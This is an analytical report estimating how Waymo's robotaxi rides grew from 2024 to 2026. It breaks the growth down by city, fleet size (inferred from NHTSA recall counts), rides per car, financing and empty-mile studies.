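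However, the CPUC's delay came too late to explain the stall. Waymo filed the request on 28 January. If the CPUC had taken as long as it did in 2024 or 2025, it would have approved the expansion between 11 and 23 March, too late to add many rides by the end of the month. The Ojai didn't start picking up riders until June. Waymo may still have been running short of new territory in California that winter for other reasons.

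Waymo's growth stalled in California in early 2026, but Ride AI reports that it accelerated sharply elsewhere. No agency publishes a count of rides outside the state, so the best available estimate is the announced national total minus the California trips. That estimate rose from about 151,000 a week in January to 192,000 in March, an increase of 41,000, compared with 9,000 in California. It is much less certain than the California figures because the national totals of 450,000 and 500,000 are rounded, and a small error in either would considerably change the estimated increase.

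## Phoenix and the seven cities added in 2025 and 2026

Outside California, passengers took about 17,600 Waymo rides a week in May 2024 and about 192,200 in March 2026. Phoenix, the only paid market outside the state then, accounted for somewhere between a third and a little over half of the increase. The seven cities Waymo added in 2025 and 2026 accounted for the rest, with Austin and Atlanta probably providing more of those rides than the other five combined.

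### Rides outside California as a remainder

Both figures are Waymo's round national totals minus California's exact trip counts, so any error in a national total carries over in full to the remainder. If Waymo averaged 480,000 rides a week over March 2026, the announced 500,000 would be 4% too high, but the estimate of 192,200 for the rest of the country would be almost 12% too high, since the correct figure would be 172,200.

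The starting figure is even less certain. "More than 50,000" rides in May 2024 could have meant 60,000, in which case Waymo would have provided 27,600 rides a week outside California, and the rise to March 2026 would be sevenfold instead of elevenfold. The number of rides added changes much less, from 174,600 a week to 164,600, so it is a more reliable measure of growth than the multiple.

The same subtraction for April 2025 gives 68,900 rides a week. Only Phoenix and Austin were open outside California then, and Austin was in its second month. Even if Austin accounted for 10,000 of those rides, Phoenix accounted for almost 59,000, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Most of the early growth outside California must therefore have come from Phoenix, where Waymo had been charging for driverless rides since 2020.

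### The seven launches

Uber began sending Waymo's cars to passengers in Austin on 4 March 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Atlanta followed on 24 June, at first in parts of the city, according to *Uber and Waymo are rolling out robotaxi services in Atlanta* (Liedtka, 2025). Waymo then opened in no new metropolitan area for about seven months. It opened in Miami in January 2026, and in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February.

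Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduced Bloomberg's breakdown of Waymo's cars and service areas by city.

| City | Opened to the public | Booking app | Cars, September 2026 | Service area, September 2026 (square miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | Waymo, and Uber for a few cars until June 2026 | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | 4 March 2025 | Uber | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | 24 June 2025 | Uber | over 200 | over 100 |
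| Miami | January 2026 | Waymo | over 200 | 100 |
| Dallas | February 2026 | Waymo | 100 | 50 |
| Houston | February 2026 | Waymo | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | February 2026 | Waymo | dozens | over 60 |
| Orlando | February 2026 | Waymo | over 50 | 60 |

The cities probably started with fewer cars and smaller areas than these. In Austin, for example, Waymo's employees could ride within 43 square miles in the spring of 2024, less than a third of the later service area. Phoenix's service area also grew, from a little over 225 square miles at the end of 2023 to 350.

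Most of the fleet figures are minimums, so they are better for comparing cities than for exact calculations. Herger's estimate of about 4 million rides a month nationwide is much too high because it assumes 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, which was roughly the total for all of California in April 2026.

### Rides booked through Uber

Waymo and Uber first worked together in Phoenix, under a partnership formed in 2023. Uber offered Waymo's cars for passenger trips and food deliveries, according to Reuters' *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix* (2026). The pilot used just over a dozen cars, an Uber spokesperson said in Quartz (2026).

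Thirteen cars could not have added much to Waymo's total. In March 2026, Waymo provided 500,000 rides a week with a little over 3,000 cars, or roughly 23 rides per car per day. At that rate, 13 cars would give about 2,100 rides a week. When the contract ended in June 2026, Waymo moved the cars back into its own Phoenix fleet.

Austin and Atlanta were a much larger commitment. Lung (2024) reported in *Uber and Waymo expand driverless ride service in two new major metros* that Uber would be the only app offering Waymo rides in the two cities. Passengers there request an ordinary Uber, and the app may match them with a Waymo if they choose one of four service levels, from the basic UberX to Comfort Electric. They can raise their chances by opting in to autonomous rides, but they cannot guarantee one (Axios, *Waymo and Uber will bring robotaxis to Austin and Atlanta*, 2024). Uber handles tasks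 such as charging and maintenance logistics, and Waymo supplies the cars and the system that drives them.

The arrangement gave Waymo access to people who already used Uber, so it did not have to build a customer base in each city first. It also makes demand for Waymo harder to judge, because someone who wanted a Waymo could still complete an Uber trip with a human driver, and someone who rode in a Waymo may not have cared whether the car had a driver.

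When Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides, it counted Austin and Atlanta, where riders book through Uber, among its ten cities, so the total presumably includes those trips. Based on the estimates below, they probably made up between an eighth and a seventh of the total.

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said the company had worked with partners early on because it lacked scale. She called the result "a little bit of a crapshoot" for riders hoping to get a Waymo, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). She said customers who knew the service from San Francisco or other cities wanted to use the same app everywhere.

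Waymo has told Uber that it will start offering rides through its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal* quotes an Uber spokesperson as saying this would end Waymo's exclusivity and let Uber bring other robotaxi companies into the two cities. Waymo's current cars in both cities will stay on Uber until at least May 2028, when the contract runs out.

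It is hard to tell whether Uber helped Waymo grow faster. Waymo has not announced another city on Uber's app since Atlanta, and its growth in Miami suggests it could grow without Uber. Miami had over 200 cars about eight months after service opened there, while Atlanta took up to fourteen months to reach that number. But Waymo had far more cars to distribute in 2026 than in 2025, which could explain the difference by itself.

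### Rider-only miles by city

The best public evidence of how Waymo's service grew in individual cities comes from its safety research. To compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, Waymo publishes the total miles its cars have driven so far without a human driver in each of five metropolitan areas. The table gives these totals in millions of miles.

| Miles driven by the end of | Phoenix | Austin | Atlanta | San Francisco Bay Area | Los Angeles |
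|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 15.4 | 0.01 | | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| June 2025 | 46.4 | 3.2 | | 29.9 | 16.5 |
| December 2025 | 68.6 | 10.7 | | 53.5 | 37.9 |
| March 2026 | 80.6 | 15.8 | 5.4 | 67.1 | 51.8 |
| June 2026 | 92.1 | 21.1 | 8.6 | 82.4 | 67.1 |

The 2024 totals are from IoT World Today's *Waymo Data Hub Shows Just How Safe Self-Driving Taxis Are* and, for Austin, from The Verge Today. The June 2025 totals are from EVMagz. Waymo did not list Atlanta in its December 2025 totals but added the city to its analysis with the data through March 2026 (Waymo, 2026).

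Dividing the miles added between two dates by the number of weeks gives a weekly average, which is easier to compare across periods of different lengths.

| Period | Phoenix: miles per week | Austin: miles per week | California: miles per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 594,000 | 61,000 | 759,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 845,000 | 285,000 | 1,713,000 |
| January to March 2026 | 929,000 | 394,000 | 2,140,000 |
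| April to June 2026 | 890,000 | 406,000 | 2,356,000 |

Waymo's mileage in Phoenix had nearly stopped growing by the time the company reached 500,000 weekly rides. Its cars there drove 22.2 million miles in the second half of 2025 and 23.5 million in the first half of 2026, a 6% increase. Average weekly mileage fell 4% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second.

Austin's miles rose 38% between the same two half-years, from 7.5 million to 10.3 million. Nearly all of that growth had happened by the first quarter of 2026, and the weekly average rose only 3% in the second quarter. Atlanta had fewer miles, with 3.2 million in the second quarter, or about 250,000 a week.

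### Why miles are an imperfect stand-in for rides

Some of these miles were driven without paying passengers. Waymo had driven 14,000 driverless miles in Austin by June 2024, when only its employees could ride there. Its data through March 2025 included driverless miles in Atlanta, three months before the public launch there (Waymo, 2025). Every total also includes miles driven with no passengers.

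Trip length matters too. A fleet that starts taking people to distant suburbs can cover many more miles without giving more rides. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports that riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area could already travel by freeway, which makes longer trips more practical. (Waymo compares crash rates on surface streets, so its published totals may leave out some freeway miles.)

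Only California has exact trip counts, so the size of the problem can be measured only there. Dividing the combined rider-only miles for the Bay Area and Los Angeles by the state's trips gives 6.1 miles per trip in the year to June 2025, 7.0 in the second half of 2025 and 7.0 in early 2026. Using miles to measure the growth in California's rides between the first two periods would therefore have overestimated it by about 15%.

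Outside California, the number of miles driven per ride seems to have been higher and to have changed in the opposite direction. Linear interpolation between the national announcements, with an allowance for the June 2025 protests, gives about 9 million rides nationwide in the year to June 2025. California accounted for 6.5 million of them, leaving about 2.6 million for Phoenix and Austin. The cars drove 34.2 million miles in those two cities, or about 13 miles per ride, nearly twice California's later figure.

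This estimate is fragile, because the national announcements gave only minimum figures. If the true national total was 10% higher, the ratio for Phoenix and Austin drops from 13 to 10. There is still reason to expect more miles per ride in Phoenix than in California, because Phoenix's cars are spread more thinly and the nearest one will often have further to drive to a pickup. In September 2026 Phoenix had about 1.4 cars per square mile, compared with 7.5 in Los Angeles and 3.6 in the Bay Area.

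### How the rides divide among the cities

Outside California, Waymo drove an estimated 9.7 miles per ride in March 2026. Its update on its first 170 million rider-only miles reported over 4 million miles a week. Subtracting California's 2.1 million leaves about 1.9 million for the rest of the country, which had 192,200 weekly rides. The numbers may be a few weeks apart, and some of the miles were tests, so the true figure for passenger service could be somewhat lower.

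The next table divides the weekly rides outside California under three assumptions about miles per ride, using average weekly miles from January to March 2026. Atlanta's average is based on an assumed 2.5 million miles in those three months, out of 5.4 million driven there by the end of March, because the cars there drove 3.2 million miles from April to June.

| Rider-only miles per ride | Phoenix | Austin | Atlanta | Left for the five cities opened in 2026 |
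|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 116,000 | 49,000 | 24,000 | 3,000 |
| 9 | 103,000 | 44,000 | 22,000 | 24,000 |
| 10 | 93,000 | 39,000 | 19,000 | 41,000 |

The average ride can't be much below eight miles, because Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta would then account for more rides than the total for all cities outside California. An average well above ten miles would leave more than 41,000 weekly rides for the other five cities, which seems like too many because they had been open for a few weeks.

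The three cities may have different ratios, and Phoenix's large area suggests that the table's estimate of its rides is too high. The fleet figures also suggest this. At 23 rides per car per day, 500 cars in Phoenix would give about 80,500 rides a week. In Austin, 300 cars would give 48,300, which is close to the estimate from miles.

Phoenix therefore probably had between 80,000 and 116,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, up from about 17,600 in May 2024. That increase is between 14% and 22% of Waymo's nationwide rise. Austin contributed around a tenth of the nationwide rise and Atlanta around a twentieth. Both cities started from zero paid rides, so all their March 2026 rides count toward the rise.

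The timing helps to explain why California's share of the national increase fell from 74% in the eleven months before April 2025 to 51% in the eleven months after. Weekly rides outside California rose by 51,400 in the first period, nearly all of it in Phoenix, and by 123,300 in the second. Phoenix can account for less than half of the second increase, even at the top of its range. The new cities supplied most of it, and Austin contributed far more than any of the others.

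### Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando

Waymo grew from three cities to ten, and four of the seven new cities opened in February 2026. Those four contributed little to the growth in rides. Waymo had about 250 cars there in September: 100 in Dallas, at least 50 each in Houston and Orlando, and dozens in San Antonio, counted here as 50. If all of them had already been carrying passengers in March, at 23 rides per car per day, they would have provided about 40,000 rides a week, or 9% of the nationwide increase.

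The four cities' actual contribution was almost certainly smaller. In late March they had been open for less than two months, and Waymo usually adds cars and lets in riders gradually. Some of their first rides may also have been free. Based on the estimates from miles, these four cities and Miami together provided at most 41,000 rides a week.

The estimate could be too low only if "over 50" and "dozens" refer to much larger fleets. With 90 cars each in Houston, Orlando and San Antonio, the total would be 370 cars and about 60,000 rides a week, or 13% of the rise. That still assumes that the September fleets were all operating in March.

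Without the four cities, Waymo would still have given about 460,000 or more rides a week in March 2026, over nine times as many as in May 2024.

Their small size also casts some doubt on the estimated increase of 41,000 weekly rides outside California between January and March 2026. Phoenix and Austin together averaged 1.32 million miles a week in the first quarter and 1.30 million in the second, so they are unlikely to have been growing fast. The increase in Atlanta's miles suggests that it might account for about 6,000 of the extra rides.

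That would leave about 35,000 rides a week for Miami and the four newest cities, which would have needed nearly 220 cars working at Waymo's average rate within weeks of opening. Waymo may have managed that. But the January total was given only as "more than 450,000", and if it was actually 465,000, rides outside California grew by 26,000 rather than 41,000.

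## How the fleet grew and how its size is known

Waymo's fleet grew nearly sixfold, from roughly 640 cars in May 2024 to about 3,700 in late March 2026, while its weekly paid rides grew tenfold. Waymo does not publish its exact fleet size, as Herger notes. Both numbers are interpolations between counts that the company had to give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, when it recalled its software.

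### Why a recall shows the size of the fleet

Waymo's recall reports are a rough guide to the size of its driverless fleet. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or equipment must report it to NHTSA and state how many units have it. For most carmakers, that number is much smaller than the number of cars they have on the road, because the defect is usually in one model or one batch of parts. Waymo's recalls have concerned its driving software, which is much the same in all its driverless cars.

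For the June 2024 recall, for example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists 672 cars, all with the defect. ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* describes them as the entire fleet. The recall followed a crash on 21 May, when an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo changed the software and the map, then reported the older versions as defective. It had updated every car by 6 June, four days before it filed the report. Waymo could give an exact number because it owns all the cars and knows which software each one runs.

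The count covers every car that can drive without a human, including those in the workshop or being tested. It leaves out cars that Waymo uses only with a specialist in the driver's seat, so it should be slightly lower than the total fleet. Waymo doesn't publish the size of either group.

The fleet size in a recall report can also be months old when the report is filed. In May 2025 Waymo recalled software after its cars had hit chains and gates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) gives the number of cars that ran software from before 7 November 2024 as 1,212. Waymo had finished replacing that software by 26 December, so the number describes the fleet in late 2024. In May 2025 Waymo reported 1,500 cars, almost 300 more, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Fleet Jumps in California as Tesla Extends Austin Robotaxi Service*.

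### The fleet counts

The earliest useful filing is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes. The later filings concern stopped school buses (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), flooded roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The newest count is from November 2026, when Waymo filed two recalls on one day. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) both give 4,488 cars.

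| Date of the count | Cars | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2023 | 444 | NHTSA recall, filed 16 February 2024 |
| Early June 2024 | 672 | NHTSA recall, filed 10 June 2024 |
| 7 November 2024 | 1,212 | NHTSA recall, filed 12 May 2025 |
| May 2025 | 1,500 | Waymo, reported by Particle.news |
| August 2025 | over 2,000 | Waymo, reported by Particle.news |
| Early November 2025 | 3,067 | NHTSA recall, filed 10 December 2025 |
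| 20 April 2026 | 3,791 | NHTSA recall, filed 6 May 2026 |
| 19 May 2026 | 3,871 (Jaguars only) | NHTSA recall, filed 17 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | NHTSA recalls, reported by Hale and Rivers |

The two counts from the spring of 2026 cover different cars. The April figure includes both the Jaguars, which use Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, and the Ojai, which uses the sixth. The May figure of 3,871 includes only cars that could drive on freeways without a human. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, that meant all the fifth-generation cars. The whole fleet in May was therefore somewhat larger.

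News reports in the autumn of 2026 mostly put the fleet at about 4,000, which was probably too low. If Waymo added cars steadily between the April and November recalls, it already had about 4,400 by mid-October. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gave a safer range of 4,000 to 4,500. Sources also keep repeating old round numbers. *Waymo*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives about 4,000 cars for November 2026 in one passage and a "current fleet" of about 2,500 in another.

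The same problem affects the end point of the tenfold rise. Waymo put its fleet at 3,000 in February 2026, but linear interpolation between the recall counts gives about 3,500 cars in mid-February and 3,682 on 26 March, when the company announced 500,000 weekly rides. The estimate of 23 rides per car per day, used above for individual cities, assumed a little over 3,000 cars. With 3,700 cars the average is about 19, so city estimates based on the higher rate, such as 80,500 weekly rides in Phoenix, should be about a sixth lower.

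The same method gives 636 cars for 9 May 2024. That may be slightly too high, because Waymo was adding cars faster as the year went on.

### How fast Waymo added cars

Using only the recall counts keeps the definition nearly constant. The last row assumes that Waymo counted its cars in mid-November. All the figures are net of any cars that Waymo retired.

| Period | Cars added | Per week |
|---|---|---|
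| 20 December 2023 to 4 June 2024 | 228 | 10 |
| 4 June to 7 November 2024 | 540 | 24 |
| 7 November 2024 to 5 November 2025 | 1,855 | 36 |
| 5 November 2025 to 20 April 2026 | 724 | 31 |
| 20 April to mid-November 2026 | 697 | 23 |

From June 2024 to April 2026, the fleet's average growth stayed between 24 and 36 cars a week. This fairly steady pace fits the nearly straight-line growth in weekly rides, provided each car's workload did not change too abruptly.

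Waymo's own announcements suggest that the fleet's growth was much less steady within 2025. They imply that it added about 11 cars a week between November 2024 and May 2025, and about 90 a week between August and November 2025. Part of that difference must come from definitions, because the August figure was a minimum and covered commercial vehicles, while the November recall covered every car capable of driverless operation. But some of the autumn increase may have been real. Extra cars, along with the recovery from the June protests, would help explain why California's trips rose so fast that September and October.

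### From the factory to the depot

Waymo buys its cars from other manufacturers and adds its driving system to them. The contract manufacturer Magna assembled the Jaguar I-Pace for Jaguar in Graz, Austria. Workers at a plant in Mesa, Arizona, which Waymo set up with Magna, add the cameras, radar, lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser beams) and computers. The car then goes to a depot in one of Waymo's cities, where staff charge, clean and repair it between shifts. Waymo leaves much of this work to contractors such as Moove, according to Sacra.

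The supply of Jaguars probably didn't hold the fleet back in 2025. Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace around the end of 2024, yet the number of fifth-generation cars in Waymo's driverless fleet rose by more than 2,600 between November 2024 and May 2026. Most of the added cars must have come from a stock of finished Jaguars. That stock was limited, so it may have constrained growth later.

Remote staff are unlikely to have been a constraint either, since about 70 agents were enough for 3,000 cars in February 2026. At the same ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 on duty at a time, a modest number for a company of that size.

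The remaining possible limits on the fleet's growth are the fitting-out in Mesa and the depots. Sacra reports that Waymo is scaling the Mesa plant toward tens of thousands of vehicles a year. Even 10,000 a year would be more than 190 a week, about five times the fastest average in the recall record, so during the rise the plant was either far from its planned output or producing cars more slowly than it could. Depots are a plausible reason for slower production, because each new group of cars needs parking, chargers and people to look after it in a particular city. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, includes the workers who vacuum the cars and plug them in among the things Waymo must expand with the fleet. Waymo has published neither the plant's weekly output nor its depots' capacity, so it is unclear which was the tighter limit.

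### The Ojai

The Ojai is an electric van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds in Ningbo and ships to Mesa, where Waymo installs its sixth-generation driving system. It carries up to four passengers, the same as the Jaguar, so it helps Waymo expand its fleet mainly by costing less.

Waymo attributes the savings partly to using less than half as many cameras as before, in a description of the new system reproduced in CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026). Lidar has also become cheaper over the past five years as ordinary cars have begun to use it. Waymo gives no price per vehicle. Sacra estimates that a fully equipped robotaxi costs $80,000 or more, and expects the new hardware and cheaper base vehicles to reduce that cost. US tariffs on electric vehicles from China could offset some of the savings.

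Zeekr started building the base vehicles for the Ojai van in December 2024, and Waymo's employees began taking driverless rides in the vans in February 2026. The first public riders followed that June, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, about eleven weeks after Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides. Jaguars therefore provided all of the paid rides during the tenfold rise.

Some Ojais were in the fleet before then, but probably only a few dozen. If Waymo kept adding about 30 cars a week after 20 April, all of them Jaguars, it had about 3,745 Jaguars on that date. That would leave about 45 Ojais in the total of 3,791.

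By November Waymo had many more Ojais. Subtracting May's 3,871 Jaguars from the 4,488 cars in the latest recall gives about 620. The actual number would be higher if Waymo had retired some Jaguars by then, and lower if it had fitted out more of them. The switch between vehicles may also explain why the fleet grew more slowly after April, since Waymo was probably running out of Jaguars before the Ojai was ready to replace them in large numbers.

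### The money behind the cars

Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, at a valuation above $45 billion, and $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion. Alphabet provided most of the money in the second round, according to Sacra. That round closed about seven weeks before Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides. Waymo would have added roughly 200 cars in that time at its usual pace, and it had probably ordered most of them before the round closed, so earlier funding must have paid for almost all of the growth in rides.

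Buying the cars used little of that funding. At $80,000 each, the 3,119 cars that Waymo added between June 2024 and April 2026 would have cost about $250 million, less than a twentieth of the October 2024 round. At twice that price, they would have cost less than a tenth of it. Waymo also had to pay for engineers, depots, testing in new cities and daily operations, but a lack of money to buy cars is unlikely to have limited the fleet's growth.

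Fares brought in too little to pay for this growth. Sacra estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $125 million at the end of 2024 and $355 million in February 2026.

In October 2026 Waymo borrowed money for the first time. Browning (2026), in *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*, reports that PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the $5 billion loan, which Waymo plans to spend on expanding in the United States and abroad. Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, cites a Bloomberg report that the interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. If Waymo has drawn the full amount, those 5.25 points alone cost about $260 million a year, nearly three quarters of its estimated annualized revenue in February. Waymo has to get many more paid rides out of the new cars to justify the debt.

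### Plans for 8,000 and 20,000 cars

Waymo intends to use part of the loan to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Collins (2026) reported an interim target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. Both targets come from people familiar with the matter, and Waymo has not announced them.

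The 2026 target looks out of reach. Waymo had 4,488 cars in mid-November and would have to add about 3,500 in six and a half weeks. That is more than 500 a week, compared with an average of 23 a week since April. At the recent pace, it would end the year with about 4,600. The target might make more sense if it includes vans that Waymo has received but not yet cleared to drive without a human, which the recalls leave out, but there would have to be thousands of them.

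Expanding the fleet from 8,000 to 20,000 cars during 2027 would mean adding about 230 a week, or nearly 300 if it started from 4,600. Either rate is at least six times the fastest average in the recall record, but within the range Waymo is aiming for in Mesa. Waymo may also get cars from a second supplier, Hyundai, which plans to build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for it, according to Stumpf. At $80,000 each, 16,000 more cars would cost about $1.3 billion, or roughly a quarter of the $5 billion loan.

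## More cars or more rides per car

Waymo's larger fleet accounts for about three quarters of the tenfold rise in weekly paid rides, and more rides per car account for about a quarter. Nearly all of the increase in rides per car came between May and October 2024. After that, rides grew only slightly faster than the fleet.

### Rides per car per day

Weekly paid rides equal the number of cars times the average daily paid rides per car times seven. In May 2024, 636 cars gave 50,000 paid rides a week, or 11.2 per car per day. In March 2026, 3,682 cars gave 500,000 a week, or 19.4 per car per day. These averages cover the whole fleet, so a car that carried passengers all day gave more rides than the average.

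Estimates of weekly rides per car depend heavily on the fleet figure used. The table compares fleet figures cited at the time with interpolations between Waymo's recall counts.

| Date | Weekly paid rides | Fleet, as quoted at the time | Rides per car per day | Fleet, interpolated from recalls | Rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 672 | 10.6 | 636 | 11.2 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | about 700 | 20.4 | 939 | 15.2 |
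| October 2024 | 150,000 | | | 1,181 | 18.1 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | about 1,500 | 23.8 | 2,071 | 17.2 |
| December 2025 | 450,000 (an estimate) | 3,067 | 21.0 | 3,211 | 20.0 |
| January 2026 | 450,000 | 3,067 | 21.0 | 3,433 | 18.7 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 3,067 | 23.3 | 3,682 | 19.4 |

The August 2024 figure of 20 rides per car is best treated as a ceiling. It relies on the "about 700 vehicles" that Roy (2024) reported for Reuters, barely more than the 672 of early June. Waymo had 1,212 cars by early November, so if the August count is right, it added almost all of the new cars in the last eleven weeks. Neowin (2024) also mentions a public-records request that found 778 Waymo robotaxis in California alone, although some of those may have been working in Phoenix. A total fleet of 778 would lower the average to 18 rides, and a larger one would lower it further.

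Both fleet figures for April 2025 are doubtful. Robonomics' *Waymo Update* (2025) pairs 250,000 weekly rides with about 1,500 vehicles, the number Waymo gave that May. That number may be too low because it covers only cars in commercial service. The interpolated figure of 2,071 may be too high because Waymo probably added more of that year's cars in the autumn. The average was therefore probably between 17 and 24 rides per car per day.

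October 2024 is the firmest of the intermediate dates, because Pichai announced 150,000 rides only nine days before the date of a recall count.

### Splitting the tenfold rise

Between May 2024 and March 2026, Waymo's fleet grew 5.8-fold and rides per car grew 1.73-fold. Together, these produced a tenfold rise in weekly paid rides. The share of the rise due to each is less obvious.

If Waymo had expanded its fleet but each car had kept giving 11.2 rides a day, the weekly total would have risen by about 239,000. If it had kept 636 cars and each had given 19.4 rides a day, the total would have risen by about 36,000. The remaining 174,000 or so of the 450,000 added weekly rides required both changes, because they came from new cars giving more rides than the old cars used to.

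Counting doublings avoids this leftover. A tenfold rise is 3.32 doublings, as calculated above. The fleet doubled 2.53 times and rides per car doubled 0.79 times, which add up to 3.32. More cars therefore account for 2.53 / 3.32, or 76%, of the rise, and more rides per car for the other 24%. The number of doublings is a logarithm in base 2, and counting tenfold steps instead, in base 10, gives the same shares.

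These are shares of proportional growth. They don't mean that 24% of the added rides took place in the old cars.

The next table repeats the split with other plausible fleets. The last row shows the split if the share of cars not carrying passengers rose from 5% in May 2024 to 15% in March 2026 because Waymo was preparing so many new cities.

| Cars in May 2024 | Cars in March 2026 | Growth of the fleet | Growth of rides per car | Share due to more cars |
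|---|---|---|---|---|
| 636 (interpolated) | 3,682 (interpolated) | 5.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 76% |
| 700 (press figure) | 3,067 (count from November 2025) | 4.4-fold | 2.3-fold | 64% |
| 672 (count from June 2024) | 3,400 (a middling guess) | 5.1-fold | 2.0-fold | 70% |
| 636 | 3,871 (Jaguars counted in May 2026) | 6.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 78% |
| 604 in passenger service | 3,130 in passenger service | 5.2-fold | 1.9-fold | 71% |

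More cars were the larger cause of the rise in every case. The lowest share is the 64% in the second row, which relies on a March 2026 fleet figure that was more than four months out of date. An error in the ride count could instead raise the share. If "more than 50,000" in May 2024 meant 60,000, each car was already giving 13.5 rides a day, rides rose only 8.3-fold, and the larger fleet accounts for 83% of that rise.

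### When each car became busier

Waymo's weekly paid rides tripled between May and October 2024. The fleet grew 1.86-fold and rides per car 1.62-fold, so the larger fleet accounts for 56% of the growth. From October 2024 to March 2026, rides grew 3.3-fold, the fleet grew 3.1-fold and rides per car rose 7%, so the larger fleet accounts for about 94% of the growth.

Waymo's CPUC filings also show this change, because they include the time that cars wait between trips. Dividing the total wait for each month by the number of trips gives an average of 38 minutes in May 2024, 32 in August, 28 in October and 19 in December 2025. Platform Aeronaut lists the totals without a unit, but they must be hours, because the December 2025 average is then close to the roughly 18 minutes that Abdelhalim reports for the end of that year.

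Shorter waits explain only part of that summer's increase in rides per car. A ride lasted about 15 minutes in 2024, so a ride and the wait before it took about 53 minutes in May and 47 in August. At 11.2 rides a day in May and 15.2 in August, each car was in service for roughly 10 and 12 hours a day. The calculation is crude, since it applies California's waiting times to the whole fleet, but it suggests that Waymo also kept its cars in service longer each day.

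A pseudonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News, jeffbee, reached a similar conclusion from the CPUC filing for that summer. San Francisco's ridership had doubled in 90 days, jeffbee wrote, without many more cars or many more trips per hour of service, because the cars were on the road for more hours each day. Los Angeles still had less than 15% of the state's rides at the end of August. If jeffbee is right, the cars Waymo already had in San Francisco produced much of the growth there, where Waymo ended its waitlist in late June. But this is one reader's interpretation of a heavily redacted filing, and it is hard to reconcile with the 778 cars in California unless many of them weren't yet carrying passengers.

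California's average wait fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 20 in April, which makes it unlikely that rides per car were lower in April than in October, as the interpolated fleet size implies. About 20 rides per car would fit better. If so, rides per car rose a little more that spring, then stayed about level for a year while Waymo's weekly rides doubled.

### The steady fleet of early 2026

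When Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides, TechCrunch inferred that the fleet had held steady at about 3,000 cars, so each car must be giving more rides. Skila AI, a news site, made the same argument using figures of 3,067 cars and 23 rides per car per day.

The arithmetic is right, but the fleet figure dated from early November 2025 and stayed in use for months. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened an investigation on 28 January after a Waymo hit a child near a school, still gives that figure as the estimated number of cars.

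If the fleet stayed at 3,067 cars while weekly rides rose from 450,000 to 500,000, average daily rides per car rose 11%, from 21.0 to 23.3. Adding only about 340 cars, for a fleet of 3,408, would have kept the average at 21.0. Waymo had 3,791 cars by 20 April, according to NHTSA. If it still had 3,067 on 26 March, it must have added 724 in 25 days, or about 200 a week, over five times its fastest average rate between any two recall counts.

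Using interpolated fleet sizes, rides per car fell slightly from 20.0 in December to 19.4 in March. But the December ride count was an outside estimate that may have dated the total too early. Measured from January, when Waymo itself reported 450,000 weekly rides, the average rose from 18.7 to 19.4. Rounding in the ride totals could produce either change. California's waiting times don't suggest busier cars either, as they were 18 minutes in both November and March.

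### The study of California's empty miles

The most detailed public evidence about what the cars do between rides is a study by Abdelhalim, a transport researcher at MIT, published in the journal Findings in May 2026. It uses the monthly totals in Waymo's CPUC reports and covers the 29 months to December 2025, in which Waymo's cars in California carried 19.3 million passengers and drove 86.3 million miles. Abdelhalim calls empty miles "deadheading", the taxi trade's term.

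Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars had a passenger on board for 53.6% of their miles over the whole period. The share was 36% in the first month, rose as the service grew, and levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 in August 2023 to about 2.8 at the end of 2025. Monthly totals can't show how the share of empty miles differs between midday and the middle of the night.

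Other analysts also used these filings. The share of miles driven empty fell from 51.5% in January 2024 to 44.3% in September 2025. The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization* describes this as an improvement but notes that much of the remainder came from waiting for a trip. Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* reports that Matthew Raifman of UC Berkeley attributed two thirds of the empty miles to waiting.

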